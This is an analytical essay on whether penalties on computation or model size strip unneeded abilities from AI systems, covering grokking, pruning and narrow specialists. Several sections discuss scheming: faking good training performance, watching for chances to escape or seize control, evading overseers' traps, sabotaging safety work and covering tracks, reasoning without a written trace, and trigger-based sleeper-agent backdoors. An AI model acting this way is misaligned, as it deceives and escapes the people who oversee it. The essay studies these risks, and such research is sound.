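1. Take a varied set of tasks of the form "here is some training data; now classify this image". Assume that the smallest circuit with good average performance on the whole set works by searching for a policy (a rule for choosing outputs) that suits the data, and then running it.
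2. Assume also that for at least one task in the set, this search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine all the tasks into one large task, which begins in any of the original ones and never crosses from one to another.
4. Good performance on the large task is the same thing as good average performance on the set. The smallest circuit for one is therefore the smallest circuit for the other.
5. That circuit runs a deceptive policy when it meets the bad task. So there is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

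Steps 3 to 5 are sound, but they only work out what follows from the two assumptions, and the substance of the argument is in those assumptions. As one commenter pointed out, the steps use no facts about deception or search and would work equally well for any other property a circuit might have on some task. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general and said that the story about search was there to make the assumptions plausible.

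The second assumption can hold because the fastest circuit need not choose the fastest policy. The circuit's running time includes finding a policy as well as running it, and the quickest search may not lead to the quickest policy. Suppose one policy takes 1,000 steps to find and 50 to run, while a leaner one takes 5,000 to find and 10 to run. The fastest circuit would use the first policy despite its 40 wasted steps, because finding the leaner one would take 4,000 more. If the circuit could find a policy once and reuse it, the leaner one would take less total time after 100 uses.

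Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". A penalty on the whole circuit does not carry over to the policies that the circuit finds. A quick search may well try simple policies first, and Hubinger thinks that simple policies for complicated tasks are often deceptive. The danger also differs from the one Christiano had in mind, because the circuit does search for a policy that works, but nothing makes it check whether that policy is safe. Hubinger left open the problem of finding an objective that would put the inner search under the same penalty as the outer one.

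### Store the answer or work it out?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, challenged the first assumption in the comments under Hubinger's post. He questioned why the fastest program would search for a policy at all. People use machine learning for image recognition because they can't write the program directly, but a direct program would be faster if they could find it. If a penalty on running time removes deception as wasted computation, it should also replace the search with the policy the search would find. For several tasks, the program could identify the task it faces and run the stored policy for it.

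Hubinger had two replies. First, every gate in a circuit counts toward the penalty, so a table of stored answers is heavily penalized even though looking something up is quick. Second, some sets of tasks have too many answers to store, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. There are infinitely many such functions, and it is hard to imagine anything much better for this than a method like gradient descent.

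Shah accepted that a table would fail on such a set, but still expected the fastest program to solve problems directly with very good rules of thumb and little open-ended search. On this view, people learn things from data when they don't know enough to write down the answer, and the ideal program doesn't lack that knowledge.

Shah's and Hubinger's positions each seem right for some tasks. Storing answers takes more resources with every added task, while a learning procedure takes about the same amount however many tasks it handles. Shah's argument holds when there are few enough tasks that storage uses less. Hubinger's first assumption becomes believable as the number of tasks grows and learning becomes more efficient than storage. Shah's argument probably applies to a route planner or a parts inspector. Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, so they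 do at least some of the run-time learning that Hubinger's argument requires. Hubinger's proof assumes, without showing, that such learning sometimes finds a harmful policy.

The dispute also concerns an ideal that gradient descent doesn't reach. Training may be unable to find Shah's direct program even if it exists. A time penalty will then select the fastest program that training can find, and that program may include a search.

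### What would scheming cost?

Scheming means performing well in training in order to gain power later, for goals the developers did not intend. It is the hardest test for any argument that penalizing computation removes unneeded abilities, because a schemer does everything the developers ask during training, so its performance need not reveal the scheming. Such a penalty can remove scheming only if the scheming itself takes significant extra computation.

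Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, lists three kinds of extra reasoning that a schemer may have to do. It has to reason from wanting something later to the conclusion that it should do well in training now, which takes some understanding of how training works. It has to check whether it can now escape or seize control, often enough to catch a real opportunity and carefully enough to avoid its overseers' traps. And it may choose to undermine its developers in the meantime, for example by planting security holes in code or deliberately doing poor safety research, in which case it also has to cover its tracks.

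The first of these probably takes little computation for a capable model. Carlsmith is less sure about the second, especially if people and other AI systems are constantly testing the model with fake opportunities. He compares it to deciding whether now is the time for a coup in a police state that watches everyone and tries to tempt people into crimes. The model has to reason about the question enough to avoid missing its chance or getting caught, but not so much that its assigned work suffers.

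Sabotage takes the most extra computation, much as a murderer has to invent an alibi and keep it consistent while an innocent suspect only has to remember where they were. But a schemer can avoid most of that computation by behaving just like an honest model until a clear opportunity comes along. Deception is also easier when the deceiver is much cleverer than the people watching.

Carlsmith weighs this extra computation against a possible advantage in simplicity. An honest model has to represent what its developers want, which may be complicated. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, because any such goal gives it a reason to do well in training. So scheming may shorten the model's description somewhat while adding some running time.

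Carlsmith then roughly estimates both the computation lost to the extra reasoning and the parameters saved by a simpler goal. Take a network with 1,000 layers that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If it needs ten steps to conclude that it should do well in training, and can't start on the task until it has done so, it loses 0.1% of its serial computation. For the saving, he assumes that a concept such as honesty takes up at most a million of a model's trillion parameters, or 0.0001%. In percentage terms, the loss is a thousand times the saving, and he concludes that the lost computation probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

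This comparison assumes that a percent of computation matters about as much as a percent of parameters. Levin's measure would give the opposite answer, because taking 0.1% longer adds only about 0.0014 to the logarithm of the running time. A schemer would therefore score better if its program were a single bit shorter. Nobody knows the rate at which gradient descent trades computation against parameters, or whether it has anything like a fixed rate.

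The loss may also be smaller than 0.1%. In a network of fixed depth, ten steps of scheming reduce performance only if the task could have used those steps. Carlsmith mentions two other ways a model might avoid the loss. Parts of the network might work on the task while other parts scheme, or a model with memory could reach its conclusion once and store it. Storing the conclusion in the weights would take up parameters, however, and training might then remove the goal that led to it, leaving "do well in training" as a plain habit.

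The effect of a penalty also depends on slack, the degree to which training tolerates small inefficiencies. An extra 0.1% of computation matters only if training is sensitive to differences that small. If doubling a model's computation would lower its loss by 4%, an extra 0.1% would lower it by about 0.006%. Carlsmith thinks differences like these "could easily be in the noise" compared with factors such as how long training runs or how much room a model gets for its notes.

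### Would a strong speed bias be worth its price?

If longer running time counts against schemers, developers might penalize it more heavily. A 2022 post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, argues for this by comparing three imaginary programs. An honest program stores a description of the training objective and pursues it. A "simple deceptive" program stores only its own simple goal, so on every task it has to work out again that it should play along and what the trainers want. A "fast deceptive" program stores both its own goal and the training objective, along with a test for whether it is still in training.

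The fast deceptive program is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so any mixture of the two penalties favors the honest one. The simple deceptive program is shorter but slower, so the outcome depends on how heavily length is weighted against time. The post argues that storing a fact usually incurs a smaller penalty than rediscovering it, because rediscovery means considering wrong answers. It supports this loosely with the example of chess programs, whose rules of thumb programmers have steadily improved. Matching a few years of those improvements through search alone would take exponentially more computing.

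The post also proposes a training method that lets the network run only a few times before each answer and slowly raises the number until it performs well. A deceptive program has to plot as well as do the honest work, so the honest program should fit within the limit first. But Colognese points out that each increase adds a whole run of the network, which may be enough for a misbehaving program to fit too. On Carlsmith's figures, an extra run adds as many as 10,000 steps, and the scheming needs only ten. Memory that lasts from one task to the next would weaken the method further, since a schemer could plot once and use the result in everything it did afterwards.

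Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, agrees that a penalty on running time disfavors schemers, but doubts that developers can use one without making their models worse. Firms build bigger models because models with more computation do better. Hubinger's main evidence is double descent, a pattern in which performance on new data first improves as models grow, then gets worse, then improves again. In the translation experiment he cites, performance on new text was worst at about the size where the model could only just fit its training data, so a developer who picked the smallest model that fit the data would get the worst results. He takes this to mean that simple explanations generalize to new cases, unlike those that are merely fast.

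The experiment gives a good reason not to choose the smallest possible model, but it doesn't show that a mild penalty on running time would do harm. It varied model size, which is only a rough stand-in for running time, and it concerns models that fit their training examples almost perfectly. Large language models usually see most of their text only once or a few times and never come close to fitting it that well. The 2022 post claims that some amount of speed bias hurts performance very little, and developers who pay for computing already apply some.

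Both sides accept another drawback of a very strong bias toward speed. Looking up the answers may be the fastest way to do well on a fixed set of examples, but a lookup table is useless on anything new. Colognese suggests testing for generalization during training and rejecting programs that fail. A commenter replied that this would mostly select lookup tables with a few extra entries for the tests.

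### Reasoning that leaves no written trace

Carlsmith's estimate concerns reasoning inside a single forward pass, where a penalty per token has no effect. To measure how much of this reasoning models can do, Redwood Research tested them on 43 benchmarks without letting them write a chain of thought. Its 2026 study, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports the results as a time horizon, which is the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time.

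This horizon has been doubling about half as fast as the horizon for software agents that can reason in writing, which doubled every 182 days in an earlier study. The doubling time without written reasoning ranged from 246 to 387 days across subject areas. The two trends were similar until GPT-4, and since then most of the improvement has come from written reasoning. The comparison isn't exact, because the tasks differ and some benchmark questions test recall more than reasoning.

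Most of the recent growth in reasoning has therefore been in written reasoning, which developers can read and charge for. Unwritten reasoning is still growing, though, and the first step of scheming needs very little of it. Judging opportunities carefully, or keeping a cover story consistent over weeks, looks much harder without notes.

A model's design also affects how much hidden computation it can do. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a measure that researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2026. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation in a model that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. In an ordinary language model, the chain is about as long as one forward pass. In a looped model, each loop lengthens the chain, which gives a scheming model more steps before it has to write anything down.

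Some hidden behavior needs almost no reasoning. In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, researchers trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the behavior survived later safety training even in models that wrote no reasoning. In follow-up work, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity could often detect when it was about to misbehave. Checking for a stored trigger takes hardly any time, so it would barely increase a penalty on running time.

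## Does a penalty on size favour narrow rules or general methods?

A general method often takes longer to run than looking up a stored answer, so a penalty on running time tends to count against it. A penalty on size can favour it, because one general method may take fewer bits to write down than the many special rules it replaces. In that case, the smallest system that does a narrow task can also do many other things. Drexler's argument depends on the system with the lowest penalty being narrow, which may not be true when the penalty is on size.

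### One very long maze

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues imagine training that favors short programs. The program is given a maze and has to output a path through it, but the training data contains only one maze.

A program that only has to solve one maze could list the turns. If every junction offers two ways on, the list takes one bit per junction. Suppose a program that can solve any maze takes 2,000 bits. The list is shorter for a route with 500 junctions, but for a route with 50,000 it is 25 times as long as the general program. Strong enough pressure on length will then select the general program, even though the task doesn't require solving other mazes.

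The example works only because the program receives a map. The general program reads the layout from the map, while the list does not use the map. Without a map, the general program would have to store the layout itself and would lose its advantage.

Hubinger and colleagues use the maze example to argue that pressure on length favours learned optimizers. But a compact general method may do very little searching. A walker can get through any maze without loops by keeping one hand on the wall, and this rule takes very few bits to describe, though it leads the walker into many dead ends. The example therefore supports the claim that compactness produces generality better than the claim that it produces planners.

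Variety in the task is a separate reason for training to favour general methods. The paper gives the effort that goes into each kind of situation as (P − f(x))/N + x, where P is the total training effort, N is the number of kinds, and f(x) is the training effort needed to build a searcher of strength x. If stronger searchers get steadily harder to build, so that f(x) = x², the best strength is N/2. With a total training effort of 10,000 and 20 kinds of situation, the best searcher has strength 10 and raises the effort for each kind from 500 to 505. With 100 kinds, it has strength 50 and raises the effort for each from 100 to 125.

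This supports the paper's suggestion of separate, restricted services, but the number of kinds is hard to count, as Hubinger and colleagues admit. Mazes could count as one kind or many, depending on how much detail is considered. A route planner has a single job but has to handle a different road network in every city. Restricting the task also doesn't reduce the pull towards a general method in the maze example, where N is already one. The model contains no penalty on length, and a strong length penalty can favour a general method however narrow the training is.

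Real training doesn't pick the shortest program. Hubinger and colleagues point out that evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, and that this favours brains with a compressible structure. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so it lacks this pressure. They list three sources of pressure toward simplicity that remain: penalties on weights, limited capacity, and the design of neural networks, which tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty.

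An experiment with visual puzzles is fairly close to the single-maze case. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark shows a few pairs of colored grids that follow a hidden rule, plus one input grid whose output is missing. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) trained a 76,000-parameter network from scratch on one puzzle at a time. The loss estimated how many bits were needed to specify the network's input and correct its output to reproduce the known grids. The shortest description of those grids should use the hidden rule, which also determines the missing grid.

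After about 20 minutes of training per puzzle, the method solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, while an ordinary image network trained on the same examples solved 0.75%. Penalizing description length does seem to favor rules over stored grids here, but the designers supplied much of the generality. They built the network so that rotating, flipping or recoloring a puzzle makes no difference, and they used other puzzles to refine the design. Each trained network also learned the rule of only one puzzle, so it isn't a general maze solver.

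### Small weights and short programs

Developers usually penalize the size of the weights, which is a poor measure of description length because a small weight can hold a lot of information in its decimal places. For example, 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1 but takes longer to write as a fraction (1117/50,000 rather than 1/10). Weight decay therefore penalizes 0.02234 less than 0.1, while a penalty on bits would penalize it more.

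In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested how different penalties affect small networks that already perform artificial language tasks perfectly. In one task, every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A perfect network counts the letters, so it works at any length. For each penalty, the researchers ran an evolutionary search that started from the perfect network and could change both its weights and its design.

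The table gives the size of the final network in bits. The percentage is how much worse the network's predictions of test strings were than the theoretical best.

| Task | Starting network | Penalty on description length | L1 penalty | Penalty on squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) |
| Two kinds of matched brackets | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) |
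| A tiny fragment of English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) |

The penalty on description length kept the general solution or found a shorter one that was nearly as good. The two ordinary penalties let the networks grow and fit chance patterns in the training data. On the bracket task, they did worse than a size cap with no penalty, which left a gap of 12.5%.

Much of the damage came from letting the search add parts. When the search could change only the weights, L1 and squared penalties left gaps of 1.2% or less on the three simplest tasks. Gradient descent also moved away from the perfect solutions under both penalties. It can't use the description-length penalty, because that penalty changes in jumps and so gives no gradient to follow. The maze argument therefore applies to ordinary training only where small weights go with short descriptions.

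### Grokking

They do seem to go together in grokking, a well-studied phenomenon in which a network first memorizes its training data and only much later learns a method that works on new data. The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With 113 hours, there are 12,769 possible sums. A network trained on some of them may soon answer all of those correctly while failing on the rest. If training continues long enough, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises steeply, often to 100%.

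Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this as a competition between two circuits, or mechanisms inside the network, one that memorizes answers and one that calculates them. Becoming more confident in correct answers lowers the loss slightly but normally takes larger weights, while weight decay shrinks all weights. Training therefore strengthens the circuit that produces the same confidence from smaller weights, which they call the more efficient circuit. If the calculating circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorizes first and calculates later.

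Memorizing becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. Suppose the calculating circuit needs 100 units of weight whatever the size of the dataset, and memorizing needs 0.05 units per example. Memorizing then needs less weight than calculating below 2,000 examples and more above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size.

To check this, they trained networks on random answers, which can only be memorized, and compared them with networks that relied almost entirely on the calculating circuit. To reach the same confidence, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the calculating networks did not.

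The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned to add and continued training them on a small subset of the sums. If the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other sums fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, which they named "ungrokking". The strength of weight decay did not affect how much accuracy the networks lost.

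They also trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums each, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended up with the two circuits roughly balanced, including one that got 83% of unseen sums right.

Ungrokking demonstrates on a small scale what Drexler predicts. When the task shrank, training removed an ability the task no longer required. But this happened only once the task had shrunk to roughly a tenth of all the sums. Above that size, the network kept a method that worked for every sum, because the method incurred a smaller size penalty than a table of the sums it needed.

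### How far the weights explain it

Later work supports part of this account. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, measured networks by the sum of their squared weights and found that it was 7.5 to 28.5 times larger after memorizing than after generalizing. In their theory, the delay between the two is proportional to

log(ratio of the two sums) / (η × λ)

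where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. If ηλ is 0.001 and the ratio is 20, the delay is on the order of 3,000 steps, and doubling the decay halves it. Across 293 training runs, delays followed this pattern closely. The theory holds only within a range of decay strengths. With too little, the network stays with what it has memorized, and with too much, it can't reach the general solution.

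*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes how, once a network fits its training data perfectly, weight decay moves it toward the smallest weights that still fit. The paper illustrates this with a model that multiplies each of three inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Its only training example has inputs of 1, 1 and 1 and an answer of 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit this example, but weights of 1, 1 and 1 have the smallest sum of squares, so the model learns to add any three numbers from a single example.

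The same example also shows a weakness of weight penalties, which favour the solution with the smallest penalty whether or not it is the correct general rule. If the correct rule had been to triple the first input and ignore the others, the training example would look identical and weight decay would still lead to addition. An L1 penalty would not favour either rule, because every set of non-negative weights that sums to 3 has the same L1 total.

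Weight decay can also keep a model from learning the correct rule if that rule needs large weights. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, studied a simple model whose inputs include one faint feature that always reveals the answer and hundreds of noisy ones that don't. The model can use the noise to memorize the training examples, but it needs large weights to amplify the faint feature. In one experiment, the signal was a hundredth the scale of the noise, and weight decay of λ = 0.001 kept the model from ever reaching 95% accuracy on new data. The model did reach 95% with weaker decay or none.

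That result also shows that grokking doesn't require weight decay, and others have found the same in neural networks. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weights kept growing. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports grokking under an L1 penalty even as the sum of squared weights rose. Varma and colleagues already knew of cases of grokking without weight decay and called their explanation incomplete. They suggested that gradient descent has a built-in bias that works in the same direction as weight decay.

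Without weight decay, though, the general solution may not last. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits for ten million steps, far longer than usual. Its accuracy on new images peaked at about a million steps and then fell to around 50%, while it still classified the training images perfectly. Weight decay reduced the fall. So weight decay can help a network find a general method sooner and keep it, though it doesn't always help, and a network can find a general method without it.

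### Small models and large datasets

Limiting the number of parameters also favours general methods, partly because it makes memorizing slow. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports experiments that trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on modular division. Each experiment was run ten times, and the networks varied in width. The smallest networks learned neither the training data nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule immediately, and only the largest memorized the training data first and learned the rule later.

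The researchers estimated that these networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. On a clock with 113 hours, memorizing half of the possible divisions takes about 43,000 bits, or some 55,000 parameters. Even so, many networks above that size learned the rule without memorizing first, because finding the rule took less time.

Song and Ye measured how long networks take to memorize by training them on random answers. Their fitted formula gives about 3,100 passes through the data when the answers take up half of a network's capacity, and about 21 when they take up a twentieth. A tight limit on parameters can therefore lead training toward a general method even when the network has enough capacity to memorize the answers.

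Language models train on far more text than they could memorize. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. (Zhu and colleagues' figure of 2 bits came from a test of knowledge.) At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much.

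Models trained on increasingly large datasets of real text memorized until they reached capacity, then stored less about individual passages and more about patterns that many passages share. A model of ordinary size therefore can't store a table of its training text. This doesn't prove that the models acquired general methods, because some of the shared patterns are facts or phrases.

### Known tasks or any task

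The competition between tables and general methods also affects how language models use their prompts. In-context learning is when a model learns a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. It can do this by recognizing which of its training tasks the examples come from, or by working out the task from scratch.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines when small transformers memorize their training tasks and when they learn a general method. In one of its three settings, each task is an urn containing several types of ball in fixed proportions. The researchers created a set of urns, repeatedly drew a sequence of balls from one of them, and trained a transformer to predict the next ball. A memorizing method stores the proportions of every training urn and works out which urn the sequence probably came from. A general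 method counts the balls seen so far to estimate the urn's proportions. This method is slightly less accurate on the training urns but works on any urn. The other two settings used straight-line prediction problems and a classification task.

With few training tasks, the transformers behaved as if they had memorized them. With many, they used something very close to the general method. In between, they started with the general method and switched to memorizing as training went on. Wurgaft and colleagues account for all three patterns with one formula for the logarithm of the odds of memorizing:

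γ × T^(1−α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

T is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing method's loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorizing and general methods, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each needs. They fitted α, β and γ to the transformers' behavior.

The first term measures the benefit of memorizing and grows with training. The second measures the extra complexity and grows with the number of tasks, since each new urn adds to what the memorizing method has to store. The general method is favoured at first because it is simpler. If training lasts long enough, even a small advantage in loss from memorizing outweighs the extra complexity.

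With only those three fitted numbers, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs well. In the straight-line problems, for example, the average R² was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the tests used toy tasks with only two plausible methods. They also compared the transformers' outputs with each method's outputs without identifying the circuits inside the transformers that produced them.

In these results, longer optimization and tighter limits on size had opposite effects, though Drexler treats them as one pressure. Optimizing longer for a fixed set of tasks made the transformers narrower, as Drexler would expect. But the narrow method was also the more complex one, because it had to store every task, and tighter limits on size favoured the general method. Transformers with wider layers memorized more, and in the formula the penalty on complexity (β) fell as the layers grew. On this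 evidence, a firm that trained a small model on a wide range of tasks would be more likely to get a general method than one that trained a large model for a long time on a few.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can produce a similar but unwanted result. If developers fine-tune a language model on a narrow kind of harmful example, such as insecure code, it may also start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, even though the training rewards only the narrow behavior. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One possible explanation is that a broad change ("be harmful") requires a smaller change to the model's weights than a narrow one ("be harmful only when writing code").

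Some evidence fits this explanation. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with only 0.5 billion parameters. It also reports that training a single rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that is trained while the original weights stay fixed, was enough to produce broadly harmful behavior. For a matrix with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, such an adapter has 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 million in the matrix itself. The broad change therefore needs few adjustable numbers, although the result doesn't show that a narrow change would need more.

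*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports fine-tuning one model on one type of harmful data under 29 learning-rate schedules, in search of one that would teach only the narrow behavior. None of them matched or improved on the usual training loss while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere. This suggests that ordinary training doesn't easily find a narrow solution that performs as well, but the test covered a single model and varied only the schedule.

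The amount of spillover is also hard to measure. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that making the test prompts longer substantially changed how misaligned the same models appeared, so comparisons between studies need care. None of these experiments compared the size of a narrow solution with that of a broad one, so the idea that compactness causes the spillover remains a hypothesis.

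### When a table or a set of shortcuts is cheaper

Regularization removes what a system doesn't need for its task. When a general method is the smallest one that does the task, a penalty on size can't remove abilities that exist only because that method also works elsewhere. For example, if a system's method for planning deliveries can also plan other things, removing that ability would require extra machinery to detect and refuse those cases.

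For many tasks, a general method doesn't incur the smallest penalty. Some, like tic-tac-toe, need only a few simple rules. Only a table can fit data with no pattern, such as random labels. A small enough set of cases also favours a table even if a rule exists, as ungrokking shows. A service that answers the same few hundred questions every day may have a set this small. Drexler's claim is most plausible for such services, provided that their models are trained from scratch or trained long enough to replace what they learned before.

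Large language models seem to use many partial methods, which fall between tables and general methods. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how several language models did basic arithmetic. The models relied on a loose collection of neurons that each apply a simple rule of thumb, such as responding when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. The researchers found neither a full algorithm nor memorized answers. The combined rules accounted for most of the models' correct answers and were already the main source of accuracy early in training.

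Varma and colleagues had anticipated this kind of difficulty. Their account of grokking assumes nothing lies between an inefficient lookup table and an efficient general circuit, but they expected realistic models to contain many circuits that vary widely in efficiency and in how fast the model learns them. Arithmetic is also a small part of predicting text, so a complete algorithm might improve the loss too little to displace shortcuts that already work on most of the sums people write down. On a task like this, pressure on size could leave a model with abilities that extend somewhat beyond its training examples and then fail, and we could not tell where from the assigned task alone.

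## Can a specialist be trained from scratch or cut out of a general model?

A developer who wants a narrow system can train a new network only on examples of the task, or take a general model and remove whatever the task doesn't use. Drexler's claim holds only if at least one of these methods produces a system that does its task well and little else. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tested both in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), and they cite Drexler's 2019 report in explaining why they want narrow systems. They point out that the best AI systems in any one field are general, so a coding assistant can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking.

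### Learning a hard task from hard examples alone

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task out of parity, which is whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input has a few control bits followed by many task bits, and each control bit has its own set of task bits. If only one control bit is on, the correct answer is the parity of its set, written as 1 for odd and 0 for even. If several control bits are on, the answer is the parity of their sets combined.

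Suppose three control bits have the task bits 101, 100 and 111, respectively. With only the first control bit on, the answer is 0, because 101 has an even number of ones. The second or third control bit alone gives 1. With all three on, the answer is 0, because there are six ones in total. A network that can already do the three subtasks has a shortcut, because it can take the parity of their answers (0, 1 and 1), which is also 0.

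The main experiment used four control bits, each paired with four of the 64 task bits, so the composite task was a parity of 16 bits. When the training mix contained the four simple subtasks and the composite task in equal parts, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion samples, and those 27 typically needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite task learned it within two billion samples. Composite examples made up a fifth of the mix, so a typical successful network had seen at most 40 million of them, compared with two billion for each network trained only on the composite task.

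Parity is hard to learn because a partial solution is no better than guessing. A network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still gets only half the answers right, so gradient descent gets no signal that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The simple subtasks replace one impractically large search with four manageable ones, and a later layer can combine the results. Networks with one hidden layer instead of two had less room to do this, and they learned more slowly and less often (19 of 40).

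An ability can therefore be useless to a service's customers but necessary for training the service. Customers who ask only composite questions never need answers to the simple subtasks, but networks that had never practiced those subtasks failed completely. However, Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that specialists in many fields learn well from data in their own field. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to train on a broad collection of text.

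Other examples are networks trained on puzzles. Liao and Gu trained each of theirs on a single ARC puzzle. The Tiny Recursive Model, published in 2025, has about seven million parameters and learned to solve Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles from examples. On ARC it beat several language models thousands of times its size.

Translation is a broader task, but dedicated systems do well at it too. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) compared NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model with 3.3 billion parameters, with GPT-OSS-20B, a general model from OpenAI about six times as large. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, NLLB-200 scored 0.918 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.942.

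In all these tasks, the input contains most of what the answer depends on, and developers can collect or generate many examples. The tasks also seem to reward partial progress. A translator that knows only common words does better than one that knows none. Narrow data for these tasks includes easy cases, such as empty roads in driving data, whereas the composite parity task had none. A coding assistant is harder to train on narrow data because its users describe what they want in ordinary language and may want software about anything, so even this narrow task requires broad data.

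### Cutting one skill out of a small network

If each skill had its own neurons, a developer could make a specialist by deleting the neurons for every other skill. Michaud and colleagues tested this on small networks that had learned two families of parity subtasks, each with three simple subtasks and their composite. They tried to keep one composite skill and remove the other. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much the loss on the wanted skill changed, and then pruned neurons starting with those that had changed it least.

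Pruning quickly degraded the wanted skill, but another 1,000 steps of training on it restored good performance even after fairly heavy pruning. Learning the skill from scratch would have taken longer, so some of the original mechanism must have survived. But even after pruning as far as the wanted skill could tolerate, the researchers could often recover part of the unwanted skill. Some neurons mattered to both skills. The amount of overlap depended heavily on a network's random starting weights, and in some networks pruning did remove the unwanted skill.

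Group lasso, the penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights to zero together, worked better. The researchers trained a network on the wanted skill for 10,000 steps with this penalty, then pruned it. This let them remove more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

This is close to a demonstration of Drexler's claim. Training penalized every group of weights the network kept, and the ability that the task didn't need disappeared. The penalty may not be the only cause, because the 10,000 steps of narrow training could have erased some of the unwanted skill by themselves. The networks were also tiny, and neither skill was useful for the other.

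### Digits and Python

Michaud and colleagues then used more natural data to compare ways of making a specialist. One task was to recognize the even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with at least 97% accuracy. They trained small networks from scratch, distilled others from a general network with two layers of 1,200 neurons, and pruned the general network. For a given number of neurons, pruning needed less data than training from scratch or distillation. With fewer than 25 neurons, only aggressive pruning consistently reached 97% accuracy.

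In the language-model experiment, the researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and retrained what remained to predict Python code. Reaching a given loss at a given size took much less data this way than training a new model or distilling one from a larger Llama. The comparison excludes the data used to train the general model, so it applies to developers who already have one. Group lasso was less useful here than in the parity networks. It made the model easier to prune, but pruning without it and then retraining was more efficient overall.

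Random pruning worked about as well as careful pruning, as long as recovery training followed. In one comparison, the researchers removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. The carefully pruned model had a lower loss at first, but by the time it had regained the original model's loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model had reached 1.301. Apparently, the model had no separate set of Python neurons that careful pruning could preserve.

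This makes it doubtful that pruning a language model mainly removes what the task does not need. Pruning may only make the model smaller, while the recovery training determines what it can do.

The study can't settle whether its narrow systems lack other abilities, because the researchers did not test the MNIST networks or the language models on anything outside the narrow task. A pruned Llama that predicts Python well might still write good French. The researchers acknowledge this limit, and add that a better pruning method might outperform the simple one they used and that their language models could probably have been trained better. They also leave open whether strong specialists are possible in general. If a general model is a large collection of separate mechanisms, developers should be able to transfer the few they need, but if its intelligence comes from a single algorithm, narrow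 systems may never match it.

### Facts or reasoning?

Other researchers have measured several abilities in the same pruned model. They have mostly used general-purpose pruning, which is meant to preserve a model's behavior on ordinary text without being tailored to a particular task. Sparsity is the share of weights that such pruning sets to zero.

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned six models with up to 33 billion parameters. Above 30% sparsity, the models became noticeably worse at answering trivia questions from memory. Their performance held up much better when the prompt contained the answer, even if that answer contradicted what they had learned in training. At 60% sparsity, they could still learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt. Models trained at different sizes showed the same pattern. A pruned model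 therefore slightly resembled the bare learner that Drexler imagined in 2015.

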